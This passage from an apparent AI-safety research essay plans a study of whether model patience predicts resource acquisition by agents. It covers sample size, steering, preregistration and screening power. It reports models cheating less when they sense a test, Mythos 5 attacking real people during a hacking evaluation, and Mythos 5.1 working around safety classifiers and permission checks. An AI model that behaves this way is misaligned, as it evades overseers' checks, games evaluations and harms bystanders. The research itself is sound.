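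40 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 14

Fourteen independent models are enough to detect a correlation of 0.7 but not much less. Similarity within families should reduce the effective sample size less for the comparison between immediate and delayed benefits, because subtracting one rate from the other cancels out a family's general tendency to acquire resources. If family explained only 30% of the variation in that difference, the 40 models would be equivalent to about 22 independent ones.

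Tasks aren't independent either. In *Instrumental Choices*, the two Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight. If all 1,680 runs were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would be about 11 to 19 points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead recalculated the gap 10,000 times, each time drawing seven tasks at random from the original seven, with repeats allowed. This gave an interval of 5.2 to 26.6 points. Drawing the models at random too gave 3.4 to 28.4. Adding environments would therefore help more than repeating the same few.

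A multilevel model can account for this structure by giving each family, model and environment its own baseline and estimating the effect of patience separately between and within families. If families with more patient models also acquire more resources, some other feature of their training could be responsible. The evidence would be more convincing if the more patient models within each family also took more of the delayed benefits.

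Developers could add many comparisons between closely matched models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots of the model from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testing a series of snapshots would show whether patience and acquisition rise together. However, the snapshots should count as repeated measurements of one model, because successive snapshots are nearly identical and capability usually rises during training too.

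Steering avoids the problem of model families because researchers compare each model with itself. Suppose steering a model to be more patient raises its rate of taking delayed benefits from 30% to 40%. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 350 runs with steering and 350 without. Showing that the increase is larger than any change for immediate benefits would take about 680 runs in each of the four conditions. The study could reasonably start with three or four open-weight models from different developers and include steering vectors for urgency and abstraction as comparisons.

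### What else to measure

Each model needs a capability score from several benchmarks, so that the researchers can calculate the partial correlation between patience and acquisition, controlling for capability. The researchers should also measure planning depth separately, because two models with the same capability score may differ in how far ahead they look as agents. The farming game provides one estimate of planning depth, and puzzles with no waiting or discounting would provide another. To test arithmetic, the researchers could state the user's interest rate in some of the money questions, so that those questions have correct answers.

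Refusal tendency matters mainly for forbidden resources. Testing models on harmless requests that look suspicious would show which ones are unusually cautious. A developer could also compare the released version of a model with its helpful-only version. If the released version takes fewer forbidden resources but has the same patience score, the safeguards have changed acquisition without changing measured patience.

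The study shouldn't control for the number of turns an agent uses, because patience may itself lead the agent to persist with a task.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may leave alone a resource that it would take in ordinary use. Anthropic looks for this suspicion in both a model's internal activity and its writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or by how much.

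Researchers who read transcripts will probably miss most test awareness. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' replies and readable reasoning and found only 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. Their models and tasks were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but test awareness can be present without appearing in a transcript.

A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can distort comparisons between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took one environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The newer model therefore cheated about 60% as often as the older one without the sentence, but only 13% as often with it. peralice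 calls the work very tentative. If the newer model were also the more patient one, the added sentence alone could make patience seem to protect strongly against cheating.

The researchers could add a similar sentence to a random half of some extra runs and measure how much each model's behaviour changes. If patience has about the same effect with and without the sentence, that effect is less likely to be a side effect of awareness. Suspicion could also distort the comparison between immediate and delayed benefits, because an agent that expects the exercise to stop at any moment has less reason to give something up for a benefit 20 steps away.

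The main analysis should keep runs in which a model says that the setting is fake, and a second analysis should leave them out. An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute shows why discarding these runs altogether would be a mistake. During a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

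### Fixing the analysis in advance

The design allows 24 possible analyses, because it has three patience measures, two kinds of permission, two ways of counting acquisition and a choice of whether to adjust for capability. If none of the effects were real and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 71%. The analyses would overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still far above 5%.

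Before collecting data, the researchers should publish a plan that names a single main test. The obvious choice is the interaction between the money questionnaire's k and delay, for permitted resources in 60-step runs, controlling for capability and capability × delay. The plan should also fix the list of models, the rule for excluding inconsistent answers and the smallest effect that would count as support for the patience-driven view. Otherwise, a supporter of any of the three views could choose a favourable threshold after seeing the results.

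A link found in 20 environments might also depend on something those environments share. A separate team should write six more, on different subjects, and keep them hidden until the researchers have fixed their equation. The researchers would then forecast, without refitting, how often each model takes the resource in the new environments. Abels and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested predictions within a game. They kept all the repeats of a scenario together, so that no scenario appeared in both the data they fitted and the data they predicted.

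Researchers should compare the forecasts with simpler ones. One would use only the average rate across models, another would add capability, and others would add k or γ. A good penalty for each forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. If an agent takes the resource, a forecast of 40% has a penalty of 0.92 and a forecast of 10% has a penalty of 2.30. If adding k to capability doesn't reduce the average penalty in the new environments, the money questionnaire has no practical value for forecasting, even if its correlation in the original 20 was significant. New models come out often enough for researchers to repeat this test by publishing a forecast for each one before it enters the sandbox.

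### How strong a link screening would need

A company that wants to screen agents needs a much stronger correlation than a researcher who wants to show that a link exists. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 50 would take forbidden resources often enough to be dangerous. The company gives all of them a patience test and flags the 100 most patient for a closer look. If both patience scores and the tendency to take forbidden resources follow a bell curve, the results depend on their correlation as follows:

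| Correlation | Dangerous agents flagged | False alarms | Dangerous agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 88 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 81 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 29 | 71 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 57 | 7 |

At 0.3, the test could still help decide which agents to audit first, since audits of flagged agents would find more than twice as many dangerous ones as random audits. But passing the test would be only weak evidence that an agent is safe, because about 4.2% of the unflagged agents would be dangerous, compared with 5% of all agents. Even at 0.7, the test would miss 21 of the 50 dangerous agents. If forbidden acquisition were more common among impatient models, the company would flag the least patient agents instead, and the numbers would be the same.

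The correlation in the table is between the measured score and the agent's real tendency, so noise in the patience test lowers it. If true patience correlates with that tendency at 0.5 and the test has a reliability of 0.6, the measured score correlates with the tendency at 0.39, and the company would flag only about 15 of the dangerous agents.

Checking the forecasts against real use would be harder still. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company, always to finish the user's task. That is fewer than 100 in a million. Most of the automated judge's flags in *SysAdmin* were correct, but it still wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the harmless tasks. At that error rate, a million completions would produce about 4,000 false alarms, so at most one flag in 41 would be correct. Human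 reviewers would have to check the flags before anyone could use them to validate a patience score.

Sandbox runs measure acquisition directly, and at the price of *Instrumental Choices*, 168 of them cost about 30 dollars per model. A patience questionnaire would save very little money, so it would be worth using only if it predicted something that a short sandbox run can't show, such as what an agent accumulates when it keeps the same accounts for months.
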